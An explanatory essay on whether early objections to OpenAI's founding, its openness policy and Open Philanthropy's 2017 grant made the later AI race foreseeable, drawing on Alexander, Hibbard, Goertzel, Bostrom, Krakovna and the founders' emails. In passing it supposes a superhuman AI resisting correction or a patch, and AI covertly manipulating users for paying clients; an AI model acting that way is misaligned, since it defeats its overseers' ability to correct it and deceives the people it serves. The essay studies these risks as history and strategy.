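# Early objections to the AI safety community's strategic bets, and whether they show the failures were foreseeable

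## What would make a failed strategic bet foreseeable?

Since 2015, people who regard advanced artificial intelligence as a danger to humanity have founded, funded and joined companies that build it. They reasoned that somebody would build it anyway, and that humanity's chances were better if some of the builders were worried about the danger. Each of these decisions was a strategic bet, meaning a commitment of significant resources, made under uncertainty, to lower the risk from AI.

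Some observers objected when the bets were made. A decade later the AI companies compete fiercely, and according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), their executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. People now cite the old objections as evidence that those who made the bets could have seen this coming. How strong that evidence is depends on what "foreseeable" means, because people use the word for several different claims.

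### The community and its fear of a race

In 2015 the AI safety community was small and did much of its thinking online. *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (Ngo, 2026) traces the community's first members to a circle of economics blogs and to transhumanist mailing lists, where people discussed using technology to outgrow human limits. Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, now thinks the community, himself included, made a string of serious mistakes. Its hub was LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's blogging. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. Effective altruists, who try to work out how money and careers can do the most good, brought larger sums. Ngo summarizes the community's plan as making alignment advance faster than the raw capabilities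 of AI.

A race between AI developers threatened that plan, because each developer in a race has reason to cut safety work to avoid falling behind. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), the rewards for advancing AI come quickly and go to the leading companies, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on other people. If two labs each suspect that their newest system is unsafe and one stops for six months to investigate, it alone loses time, and if its rival carries on, the delay may protect nobody. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion from about 2021, one commenter added that two leading labs are much harder to coordinate than one. Coordination matters most when AI is close to human level, which is also when the temptation to hurry is greatest.

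OpenAI's founders had a different fear, that one company would win. A lawsuit made their emails public, and a LessWrong user compiled them as *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The founders often discuss DeepMind, then the leading lab. Elon Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

### The bets

- 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London to build AI of general ability. The safety community helps. Yudkowsky introduces Hassabis and Legg to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm becomes an early backer. Musk puts in $5 million in 2013, according to Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, and Google later buys the company.
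- May 2015: Sam Altman, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, writes to Musk that humanity almost certainly cannot be stopped from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should do it first.
- 11 December 2015: Altman, Musk and others launch OpenAI as a non-profit. OpenAI (2015) announces $1 billion in commitments and promises openness: it will encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and share any patents with the world.
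- March 2017: Open Philanthropy, a large funder that GiveWell (2017) describes as having begun as its own partnership with the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, announces a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, joins OpenAI's board. (The funder has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025.)
- Beginning of 2021: former OpenAI staff found Anthropic under the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. In May Anthropic (2021) introduces itself as "an AI safety and research company" and reports raising $124 million, in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. About a dozen other OpenAI alumni have reportedly joined by June, according to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021).
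- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and many billions of dollars flow into the field.

Anthropic is the clearest case of a safety-branded lab, a company that builds frontier AI and says reducing AI risk is a main reason it exists. OpenAI made a similar claim when it began.

Of these bets, the 2017 grant to OpenAI has the fullest public record of what the funder expected to gain. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and comparatively little from the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks, and a funder close to OpenAI could encourage alignment research there. Before renewing the grant, it planned to ask whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing risk, or whether its own involvement was tangibly pushing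 OpenAI in that direction. These criteria let us judge whether the bet failed by the funder's own standard rather than a critic's.

The same page discloses that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. So Open Philanthropy knew more about OpenAI than almost any outsider, and got part of its advice from OpenAI employees. Both facts affect what a careful person in its position could have seen.

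### Warned and ignored, or always warned?

Fowler argued in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* (2024) that OpenAI was failing to put safety ahead of capabilities, and that this was the "default outcome" because people seldom turn down huge profits and power, whatever they promised beforehand. He wanted outsiders to re-examine potentially every major decision involving the people behind the 2017 grant to OpenAI. One commenter paraphrased his argument as saying that the grant was so obviously bad, given what people knew at the time, that everyone involved deserves much less trust. Fowler confirmed that the paraphrase was accurate. The commenter thought such an argument could work in principle, but said Fowler had come nowhere near showing that the grant was obviously bad in 2017.

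The opposing view is that every large decision attracts objectors, most of whom are forgotten, so after a failure it is easy to find one whose warning fits. A participant in the same discussion, writing with some bitterness, wanted everyone to voice their opinions a lot so that they could later point out that they had been saying this all along. If a community took that advice, someone would have predicted every failure.

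For these particular bets, though, "someone always warns" may be too generous to the community. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, his second post on the subject, Ngo finds very few public discussions before ChatGPT of whether the AI companies deserved criticism, and he blames a fear of offending powerful people. When he reread one critical post from those years, he found he had downvoted it, he thinks because he was scared that the community would alienate OpenAI. If he is right about the fear, the written record undercounts the people who had doubts, and the few public warnings are more informative because they were rare.

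### Four claims that need different evidence

Much of the quarrel comes from sliding between four claims.

The weakest claim is that someone predicted the outcome, meaning it was *foreseen*. One dated document can establish this but little else, because a community that argues in public for years will have produced a prediction of nearly every outcome.

An outcome was *foreseeable* if a careful person with the information then available would have given it substantial probability. An outcome can meet this standard even if no critic warned of it. Fowler's appeal to how people behave around large profits depends on the history of companies, and would even if nobody had objected to the grant. The information available also depends on who was deciding. When the commenter pointed to what prediction markets had expected of OpenAI, Fowler answered that Open Philanthropy had been close to the company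 and had much more information than the average bettor.

Another claim is that the decision-makers knew of the prediction. The evidence for this comes from documents and is sometimes very good. Open Philanthropy, for example, listed a 2015 blog post objecting to OpenAI's openness, "Should AI Be Open?", among the sources for its grant to OpenAI. But a funder who knew of an objection may have weighed it and rejected it for decent reasons rather than ignored it.

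Blaming people for a failed bet means claiming that they *should have acted* on the prediction that it would fail, and that depends on the stakes and the alternatives as well as the odds. A one-in-ten chance of disaster can be enough reason to refuse a bet, while a bet that will probably fail can still be worth making if success would be valuable enough. One commenter on Ngo's retrospective suspects that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment, and that drawing attention to powerful AI was bound to make some people race towards it. If so, the commenter writes, "it's not clear that mistakes were made", because there may have been no better option. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a 2026 reply to Ngo, argues similarly that trusting Anthropic too much could be a mistake if there were a different plan, but its author cannot find one. People who reply this way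 can fully accept the critics' prediction and still deny that it should have changed anyone's decision.

A 2015 blog post and a 2017 source list show that someone saw a danger and that the funder had heard of it, but most of the case for negligence would still have to be made.

### Two ways in which the ending distorts the judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. For example, when a couple divorces, their friends may recall that the match never looked right, even though none of them would have predicted a divorce at the time of the wedding. Psychologists have measured the effect in experiments since the 1970s.

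Hindsight can easily distort judgments about OpenAI's early history. In February 2016 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, and that massive computing clusters were worth having but "play a less important role". Today it seems obvious that progress in AI would come from such clusters, that a non-profit could not pay for them, and that commercial pressure would follow. Anyone who calls the later scramble for capital predictable has to explain why one of the field's best-informed researchers thought clusters mattered less than new ideas.

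Outcome bias is the mistake of judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what the decider knew. If a man drives home drunk and arrives safely, his choice was as bad as it would have been had he hit someone, yet most people will judge him more gently. The two errors can occur separately. Someone who correctly remembers that a bet had a 20 percent chance of going wrong may still condemn the person who took it just because it went wrong.

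Fowler's critic identified a likely case of judging the 2017 grant decision by a later event that could have gone either way. Fowler had counted it against the grant that OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in 2023 and could not make the dismissal stick. The critic replied that markets at the time gave a substantial chance that Altman would stay out, and that if he had, Fowler would hardly have called the grant's effect on governance underwhelming.

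Open Philanthropy had described its approach as a willingness to invest heavily "for a relatively small chance of very large impact", so disappointment was the most likely result from the start. This is a fair defence if a bet achieves nothing, but a much weaker one if it makes matters worse, as the critics allege. The published reasoning does not discuss the possibility that supporting OpenAI would contribute to a race. However, Open Philanthropy also said that communicating its full thinking on the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult", so it may have considered this possibility without writing about it.

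### Five checks on an old objection

A critic who turned out right may have understood the situation or may have been lucky. Statisticians would compare these explanations with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the critic's record is if they had real insight than if they were guessing. Nobody can calculate that exactly for a blog post, but five questions give a rough idea.

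1. Is the objection dated before the outcome? Memories do not count. One participant in the Fowler discussion thought that, as a newcomer, they would "probably have reflexively decried" the grant, which is honest and proves nothing. Copies made at the time are better than pages that their owners can edit. OpenAI's launch statement, in the version that Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, posted that same day, wants AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely"; on OpenAI's own site the phrase now reads "as possible". The date of the decision matters too. The LessWrong discussion of about 2021 came before ChatGPT, so it can show that people foresaw trouble, but it came years too late for anyone to have ignored it when founding OpenAI.

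2. Does it name a specific result? "This will end badly" fits almost any ending. In that same discussion one commenter held that the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had raised the odds of doomsday, which no observer can check short of doomsday. Another held that OpenAI's publications would draw more companies into building general AI and bring in more investment. One can count companies and dollars.

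3. Does it name the mechanism that operated? People can be right for the wrong reason. A critic who feared that OpenAI would hand dangerous models to everyone earns limited credit if the harm came from a company that kept its models to itself and sold access to them.

4. What else did the same critic predict? Yudkowsky is among OpenAI's severest critics, and Ngo credits the early community around him with great prescience about AI. Ngo also judges that events have vindicated Christiano, who expected AI to improve much more gradually than Yudkowsky did. One success picked out of a mixed record says little about whether a decision-maker should have deferred to its author.

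5. What did other critics predict? The proportion of comparable warnings that come true is their base rate, and the warnings that people still quote are a poor guide to it. They survive because they came true, which is a selection effect. The founders of OpenAI were issuing warnings of their own. Musk thought that a victory for DeepMind would be "really bad news", and he helped to start OpenAI in part to prevent one. A person in 2015 who had resolved to heed the warnings about AI would still have had to choose between people who feared a single winner and people who feared a race.

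## What did critics say about OpenAI's openness in 2015 and 2016?

OpenAI's founders defended their promise of openness in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy, published on launch day, 11 December 2015. Six days later Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, quoted the interview at length and attacked the founders' reasoning in *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015). Open Philanthropy later listed the essay among its sources.

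### The founders' case: many AIs would check one another

Musk told Levy that some people wanted many AIs and others wanted a small number, and that "probably many is good". Altman wanted AI to strengthen individuals and be free to everyone, instead of belonging to a single entity vastly more powerful than any human. He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and said that everybody, not just Google, could use it when it did.

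Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Musk said the founders had debated the question quite a bit. Altman replied that most people are good and together they contain the few who are not. He thought many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing would counter a lone AI that went wrong.

This balance-of-power argument assumes that AIs will do what their owners want, that none of them can get far ahead before the others catch up, and that defenders can stop attackers. These are large assumptions, and critics challenged all of them.

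The launch statement was more guarded than the interview. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the statement on 12 December with the qualification "safely", but the word was gone when Alexander quoted the same sentence five days later. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, later explained on Reddit that he had removed it because it sounded as if OpenAI were trying to get out of sharing the benefits fully. A commenter copied his answer beneath *Should AI Be Open?* on Alexander's blog. In it Brockman also called openness a tactic that served OpenAI's mission, and said that safety would come first if it conflicted irreconcilably with openness. But Alexander was answering Altman's promise to Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

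### Alexander: the least careful developer would set the pace

Alexander began with a parable in which a far-sighted elite in 1920 worries that one nation will monopolize the atomic bomb. The elite's physicists invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, though a small mistake in assembly will destroy a hemisphere. To prevent a monopoly, the elite sends instructions to every household in the world, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

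The parable assumes what Alexander needed to show, that AI resembles a bomb which goes off when amateurs build it. His argument for this began with the claim that Levy and the founders had picked the wrong villain. If Dr. Evil could really use a superintelligent AI, Alexander wrote, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because at least somebody would have it under control. He proposed two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test one for as long as it takes to be confident that it is safe. Dr. Amoral does not worry about this and wants to finish first. The reasoning then goes like this:

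1. Skipping the safety work saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins any race between equals.
2. Dr. Good can win only with a head start. The hope had been that the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good's team.
3. If Dr. Good publishes the team's discoveries, Dr. Amoral has them at once, and the head start disappears.
4. Somebody is always the most careless developer in the world. Once everyone has the designs, that person decides when to switch on a superintelligence.

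In Alexander's scenario, one careless developer is enough to cause disaster, even if nobody is malicious and every other developer is careful. Altman's analogy is therefore a poor answer to it. A good majority can restrain a criminal after the first crime, but nobody would be left to respond to the accident Alexander described.

The argument depends on a hard takeoff, a jump from weak to far superhuman AI that is too fast for people to correct mistakes. Without one, Dr. Good's extra months of testing would matter much less. Alexander imagines an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and, by 1 February, has solved one of the great open problems of computer science and begun to build a ring around the sun.

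He gave several reasons to expect this. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only some tens of thousands to get from there to people with nuclear weapons. He also thought the limits on human intelligence were accidental, such as the size of a head that can pass through a birth canal, and didn't apply to computers. So the hard part of the engineering might come well below human level, and after a few basic principles, progress might consist of simulating more neurons. These are reasons to expect acceleration, but they are little help in predicting how many years it would take, since even the fast stage of evolution lasted tens of thousands of years.

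His other premise was that powerful AI would be difficult to control. Computers do what people tell them to do, which is often not what people meant. Google's engineers had spent years perfecting Google Maps, and it still occasionally directed drivers off a cliff. Google can patch its program, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist a patch, just as humans would resist aliens who came to correct a mistake in our design. Tests on a cow-level system also wouldn't reveal how it would behave once it was superhuman, because it would then have far more ways to cause trouble. Preparing for a superhuman system would take long and careful work, and Alexander thought open release would leave no time for it.

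He conceded that OpenAI's policy would make sense in a world where AI "saunters lazily" from below human level to above it. There would then probably be many AIs of roughly equal ability, and people could adjust them until they cooperated. The main worry would be who controls them, and openness would stop any one owner from gaining too much power.

Even there, Alexander doubted that the benefit was large. Microsoft had once looked like an unstoppable monopolist, until Apple and Google overtook it. He expected a government to break up or regulate an AI company that grew too powerful. If Google took over the world in secret, he was not sure that its co-founder Larry Page would be a worse ruler than the existing ones. This is the weakest part of the essay, because it compares a mild version of concentrated power, in which rich people get premium software, with the most extreme version of an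 accident, in which everybody dies. Alexander did consider an AI strong enough to defeat the US military, but he answered that this could only happen in a fast takeoff, where giving Dr. Evil the research would be a mistake anyway.

Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) survives in versions that differ on a point relevant to judging Alexander's foresight. The copy published by the Future of Life Institute, dated 17 December 2015, contains a forecast: "Unfortunately, I think we live in a different world", one where AI becomes superhuman quickly and is very hard to control without preparation. Another blog's extract, dated 26 December, has the same sentence. In the version now on Alexander's own blog, Alexander only asks what would follow if progress were not slow and control not easy. The December wording is the better test of foresight because it is dated before the outcome and makes a claim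 that events could refute, whereas a question can hardly be refuted.

### "An act of desperation"

At the end of the essay, Alexander asked why Musk, Altman and others who had read about the danger and took it seriously would do such a thing. He hoped they knew something he did not or, failing that, had made a simple error and would correct it.

He feared a third explanation, that OpenAI was "an act of desperation", a risky attempt by Dr. Good to get ahead and make room for at least some safety research. From talking to some people in the field, he had the impression that competition was heating up. Various teams led by Dr. Amorals were moving faster than anyone had expected, and a careful developer could hardly keep up while staying careful. He thought help from academics and open-source programmers might be enough. If that was the strategy, he would not question people who knew more than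 he did. He hoped only that they would not skimp on safety research, and that they had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

So the essay is poor evidence that anyone foresaw OpenAI starting a race. In Alexander's account, the race came first and OpenAI was a response to it. He predicted that publishing would help the less careful teams keep up, but not that a new, well-funded laboratory would attract rivals and investment just by existing. Almost none of his criticism would have applied if OpenAI had kept its results to itself. His evidence for the race was also thin, since he did not say whom he had talked to. The founders' private worry about DeepMind fits his impression, but he had no access to their emails.

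### Hibbard and Goertzel: secrecy is the greater danger

In early 2016 Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher at the University of Wisconsin, and four co-authors started a petition for more openness than OpenAI had promised. In *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard, Baladis and colleagues asked the public to demand that developers build and deploy advanced AI "in a transparent and open way". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, was sympathetic but objected. Replying on 15 March to Hibbard's *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016) in the campaign's discussion group, she wrote that the petition combined two different demands. She supported transparency about what AI is used for and how it works, but she thought open-sourcing advanced AI would be dangerous, especially if the code had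 bugs or lacked safeguards against bad actors. She quoted an OpenAI researcher who had told an interviewer that the organization was not obliged to share everything and that its name was in this sense a "misnomer".

Hibbard posted a response the next day. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016), which has the same date, names Alexander's essay and argues against it. This is probably the published response to Alexander that Krakovna mentioned, without naming its author, in an article that August.

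Hibbard rejected the hard takeoff. He expected the first human-level AI to need so much computing power that only a few institutions could build it. The winner would probably be using that power efficiently already, leaving little room for a sudden leap. He also argued that intelligence depends on knowledge, and that an AI has to interact with the world to gain more of it. His final argument was based on mammal brains, which vary in volume by a factor of 10,000 but all have a "network diameter", a measure of how many links separate one neuron from another, of about 2.6. Larger brains keep it there by having more connections per neuron, so adding neurons to an AI might become steadily harder. Alexander had also reasoned from brains but reached the opposite conclusion, which suggests that brains were a poor guide.

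The point about computing power is a stronger objection to Alexander's case. His Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and runs them on a supercomputer, but the most careless person in the world probably does not have one. Hibbard thought that governments could find the few secret projects large enough to matter, and would stop them if the public demanded it. He did not say what would happen if the careless developer were itself a government, or a company that the government wanted to win.

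Hibbard defended openness but did not accept the founders' reason for it. He thought a slow takeoff would leave a few large AIs in charge instead of many equal ones, because the first systems would earn money, which would buy more intelligence. He most feared social manipulation. Many internet services were free because other people paid to influence their users. An AI that talked with people could slip persuasion into the conversation, and in time its owners could control society. Alexander had trusted the government to regulate such abuses, but Hibbard expected companies to capture the regulators of anything so complex, unless the public could see what the systems were doing. Volkswagen had recently shown how trade secrecy lets a company misrepresent what its software does.

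He also asked how anybody would know that Dr. Good was good. Alexander's argument depends on a careful team having a lead and the sense to use it well, and outsiders cannot check whether a secret project has such a team.

Ben Goertzel, a co-author of the petition who led an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), joined the debate on 20 March. In *Transparent AGI* (2016) he wrote that the disagreement depended on how people expected AGI to arrive. If it required one simple trick, there was a reasonable case for keeping the trick secret, as long as one trusted the people who knew it. Alexander's guess about a few principles and more neurons comes close to this view. But if AGI emerged from many components over years of work, secrecy would fail, because employees change jobs and companies are bad at keeping secrets for long. Goertzel also argued that a large and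 varied community would build a sounder system than a company whose commercial goals made it overlook certain risks, and that a closed military project might well start an arms race. He admitted that he had no decisive argument for openness, but denied that "bad guys can take it" was a decisive argument against it.

One of the almost 800 comments under Alexander's essay supports Goertzel's view. If building a superintelligence takes a hundred steps and the first ninety-nine have been public for years, many people will have looked for mistakes in them. A secret crash programme might reach the last step with its early mistakes still in place. This is a good argument if the dangerous flaws are ordinary bugs that readers can spot, but it does not help much if, as Alexander feared, they appear only once the system is superhuman.

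### Bostrom: openness helps now and could hurt later

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* was behind Alexander's picture of the danger, examined openness more systematically than any of the bloggers had. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), he wrote that he knew of no earlier academic work that addressed the question directly. The draft was circulating by 4 May 2016, when O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) recommended it to programmers, and the paper was published in a journal in 2017. Bostrom thanked DeepMind's three founders and Paul Christiano, who would later advise Open Philanthropy, for comments or discussion, but he did not list any of OpenAI's founders.

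He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing code and publishing algorithms and ideas as soon as practical. The large companies already did much of this, partly because talented researchers want to publish and build a reputation. He favoured almost any increase in openness in the near term. Free code lets more people use existing techniques. The effect on new research is harder to predict, since companies may invest less in ideas they cannot keep to themselves, but a charitable lab that published its basic research would plausibly speed up the field a little. He expected faster progress to do more good than harm at this stage, despite risks such as autonomous weapons and surveillance.

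He distinguished two long-term problems: the *control problem*, his term for alignment, and the *political problem* of ensuring that people empowered by AI use it for the common good.

His main worry about control was that openness would make the final stage of the race closer. If all developers have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be near the front. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test, and nobody can begin until the rest of the AI works. A developer with a two-year lead can do this work and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would lose first place, perhaps to somebody less careful. A developer with a short lead could also lose it if safety reduces performance, for instance by making the AI run a hundred times slower. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without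 safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree to wait.

Bostrom's argument rests on weaker premises than Alexander's. It requires only that making AI safe takes time or reduces its performance, and that the lead matters enough for developers to fear losing it. It does not require AI to go from cow-level to superhuman intelligence in a month, so a reader who rejected a hard takeoff in 2016 could have dismissed most of Alexander's essay but would still have had to answer Bostrom's argument.

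Bostrom gave the founders some credit on the political problem. He quoted Musk's hope that if everyone had AI powers, no small set of people could have "AI superpower", and he agreed that openness made a takeover by one developer less likely. But he argued that openness would also change which developers could win, and he illustrated this with a toy model in a footnote. Suppose an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds ideas at random at a rate *r* per year. Someone working alone for *y* years finds any given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. A group of *n* people finds any given idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to find them all. If *p* is 10 percent and *q* is 60 percent, the group has 6 times the chance when one idea is missing, but nearly 8,000 times the chance when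 five are. Secrecy therefore favours large organizations, which can make every discovery themselves. When everything except the last idea is public, a small team's chance is roughly proportional to its size. Bostrom concluded that if that last idea sets off a hard takeoff, openness makes it more likely that a small group captures the future, which is what Musk hoped to prevent.

That holds if ideas are the bottleneck. If computing power is the bottleneck, openness about ideas favors whoever can buy the most computers, usually those already rich and powerful. Bostrom did not know which would be the bottleneck.

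He was sceptical of Altman's claim that many AIs would restrain one another. He noted that competition among many humans did little for the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them. Openness might even make the AIs more alike, because labs would build on the same code, and then one flaw could affect all of them. Attack might also be easier than defence, for instance if engineering a destructive microbe became easy while stopping it remained hard. In that case, every additional owner of advanced AI would add to the danger.

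But openness could also help with control. Outsiders may care more about the public good, and they can correct a lab's groupthink. Bostrom suspected that developers deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because capability is tested constantly. And if rivals trust that they will share in the benefits whoever wins, they have less reason to hurry.

Bostrom gave a different answer for each kind of openness. He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good and openness about goals and governance was generally good. Openness about capabilities would help society prepare, although in one model he cited it made the race worse. For science and code, the answer depended on timing. If advanced AI was far off, anything a lab published in 2016 would have spread anyway before the critical stage, so the lab could start open and close later. OpenAI's founders had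 discussed such a switch privately in January 2016. But Bostrom pointed out that if a lab can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness today doesn't guarantee that it will share advanced AI, and such a guarantee was one of the main reasons to want openness.

He called his conclusions tentative. His analysis counts against full openness about code and science in the final stages of AI development if the aim is to reduce the long-run risk of extinction. Openness looks better for the aim of benefiting people alive today, because it may bring the benefits sooner and spread them more widely.

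### Krakovna: decide separately what to share

Krakovna returned to the subject on 3 August in *Clopen AI* (Krakovna 2016), whose title borrows the mathematical term for sets that are both open and closed. She proposed a compromise between openness and secrecy, since complete secrecy would let one organization determine an AGI's values and complete openness would invite misuse. She accepted Bostrom's view that strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards, should be public, and looked more closely at technical information.

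She thought papers and data were fairly safe to share, because reconstructing a working system from a paper is hard. Releasing all the code needed to run an AGI would be "extremely unsafe", particularly before extensive testing, since anyone with enough computing power could run it and nobody could easily shut it down. But developers might publish the part of the code that defines the system's goals and withhold the part that makes it good at achieving them. The public could then check whether the goals reflected society's values.

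Krakovna acknowledged that outsiders can hardly verify how much a company is sharing, and proposed joint guidelines instead of enforcement. Such guidelines would not solve Hibbard's Volkswagen problem, because a company could publish one objective and run another. Her proposal also depends on the objective being a readable part of the program, separate from the rest. Still, her compromise would have met Alexander's main objection while keeping most of what researchers gained from publishing.

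### The predictions and their conditions

Nearly all the predictions in these texts are conditional, and later events count for or against an author only where the condition held.

| Who | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Musk | Many people have powerful AI | Their AIs together stop the occasional bad actor |
| Alexander | Takeoff is hard and control is difficult | Publishing lets the least careful developer launch a superintelligence before anyone has made it safe |
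| Alexander | Progress is slow and control is easy | Many roughly equal AIs coexist, and openness limits any one owner's power |
| Alexander | One company dominates AI without a hard takeoff | Competitors or the government cut it down to size |
| Alexander | Competition is as intense as he had heard | Developers sacrifice other values, including caution, to avoid falling behind |
| Hibbard | Human-level AI needs computing power that few institutions have | Takeoff is slow, and a few large AIs dominate |
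| Hibbard | The public does not insist on transparency | AI manipulates its users on behalf of paying clients |
| Goertzel | AGI takes years of gradual work on many components | The designs leak, even from companies that try to keep them secret |
| Goertzel | A military develops AGI in secret | An arms race may follow |
| Bostrom | Code and science stay open into the final stage | More developers reach the front, and the leader cannot pause or accept a slower, safer system |
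| Bostrom | All developers have the same algorithms | Computing power and data decide who leads |
| Bostrom | A lab can stop being open whenever it chooses | Its early openness does not guarantee that it will share advanced AI |
| Krakovna | Someone releases all the code for an AGI before testing it thoroughly | Anyone with enough computing power can run it, and shutting it down is difficult |

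## Did the founders hear the objections to openness, and what did they change?

Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's founders on 2 January 2016, sixteen days after he posted it, when Demis Hassabis, who ran their main competitor, DeepMind, emailed it to Musk under the subject line "congrats on the falcon 9". The full exchange became an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit over whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints it.

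### An hour on 2 January

Hassabis wrote to Musk about the interviews in which Musk, Altman and others had been praising open-source AI. He presumed Musk realized that open-sourcing would not magically solve the safety problem. He wrote that there were many good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to *Should AI Be Open?* for the more obvious ones, mentioned other important considerations without naming them, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

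Six minutes later Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Sutskever replied within the hour. He summarized the essay as saying that if a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything helps someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, it would make sense to "start being less open". He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

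None of them repeated the argument Musk and Altman had given Levy three weeks earlier, that many AIs would keep one another in check. The exhibit also contains no reply to Hassabis, so it doesn't show whether Musk ever sent him the counter-arguments.

The public first saw the exchange in March 2024, when OpenAI (2024) published some of its early emails to show that Musk had never expected it to open-source AGI. In the post's main text, the quotation from Sutskever stops just before his remark about recruitment. The remark was in the copies of the emails that OpenAI posted, and VentureBeat quoted it the next day. OpenAI left the link to Alexander's essay legible but blacked out the sender's name, and only the trial exhibit identified him as Hassabis.

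### What the emails can prove

They prove that the founders knew of the objection. Few old warnings are so well documented as having been received. Sutskever understood the objection and accepted its conclusion for the stage when Alexander thought openness would be most dangerous.

It is much less clear that the essay changed anyone's mind, because the founders had been planning limits on openness for months. In June 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that they would keep discussing what to open-source. In October he proposed a safety board, with himself and Musk as its first members, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). In an email of 20 November, later published by OpenAI (2024), he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the lab released technology that might compromise humanity's safety.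 Alexander had hoped the founders had some process for deciding what to hold back. Altman had proposed one a month before the essay appeared, although he then told Levy that everyone would get everything.

So by launch day the public message was already more open than the private plan. Recruitment explains at least part of the difference. Brockman wrote in November that the announcement most needed to appeal to researchers, or at least to the ones they wanted to hire. Musk wrote on 8 December that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join.

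The founders did not hide for long that they expected to become less open, so it is a little too harsh to conclude that they advertised a policy they expected to abandon. In March 2016 a fact-checker from Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted an answer saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved it. However, Brockman's draft did not mention recruitment, and a researcher weighing job offers in December 2015 would have read Altman's promise without the qualification.

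Musk had helped to found OpenAI largely because he feared DeepMind, and had suggested calling it "Freemind" to mark the contrast. Hassabis, who forwarded the essay, had a reason to call openness dangerous whether or not it was, because both labs wanted the same researchers and OpenAI would appeal to them less if it published less. Musk could fairly have given his opinion little weight. Alexander had no such interest, and the merit of his argument doesn't depend on who forwarded it. Sutskever seems to have treated it that way, since he discussed the essay and ignored the sender.

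Sutskever's concession also required little of OpenAI. He agreed that it should become less open at some later time, but he didn't say how anyone would recognize that the time had come. In the meantime, OpenAI could keep using the promise of openness to recruit. Alexander's essay gave a reason to settle that question early, since in a hard takeoff there might be only weeks between an unimpressive AI and an uncontrollable one.

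### Closing by degrees

Over the next two years the founders and their associates found other reasons to share less. In July 2017 Musk warned Sutskever and Brockman that China would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. Early in 2018 Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI to work at Tesla, told him that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google. Karpathy wrote that a lab in that position might be making things worse by continuing to do its research in the open, because Google could easily copy any advance and use it at scale. This resembles Bostrom's point that when everyone has the same ideas, whoever has the most computers has the advantage. It differs from Alexander's worry, which was about the least careful developer.

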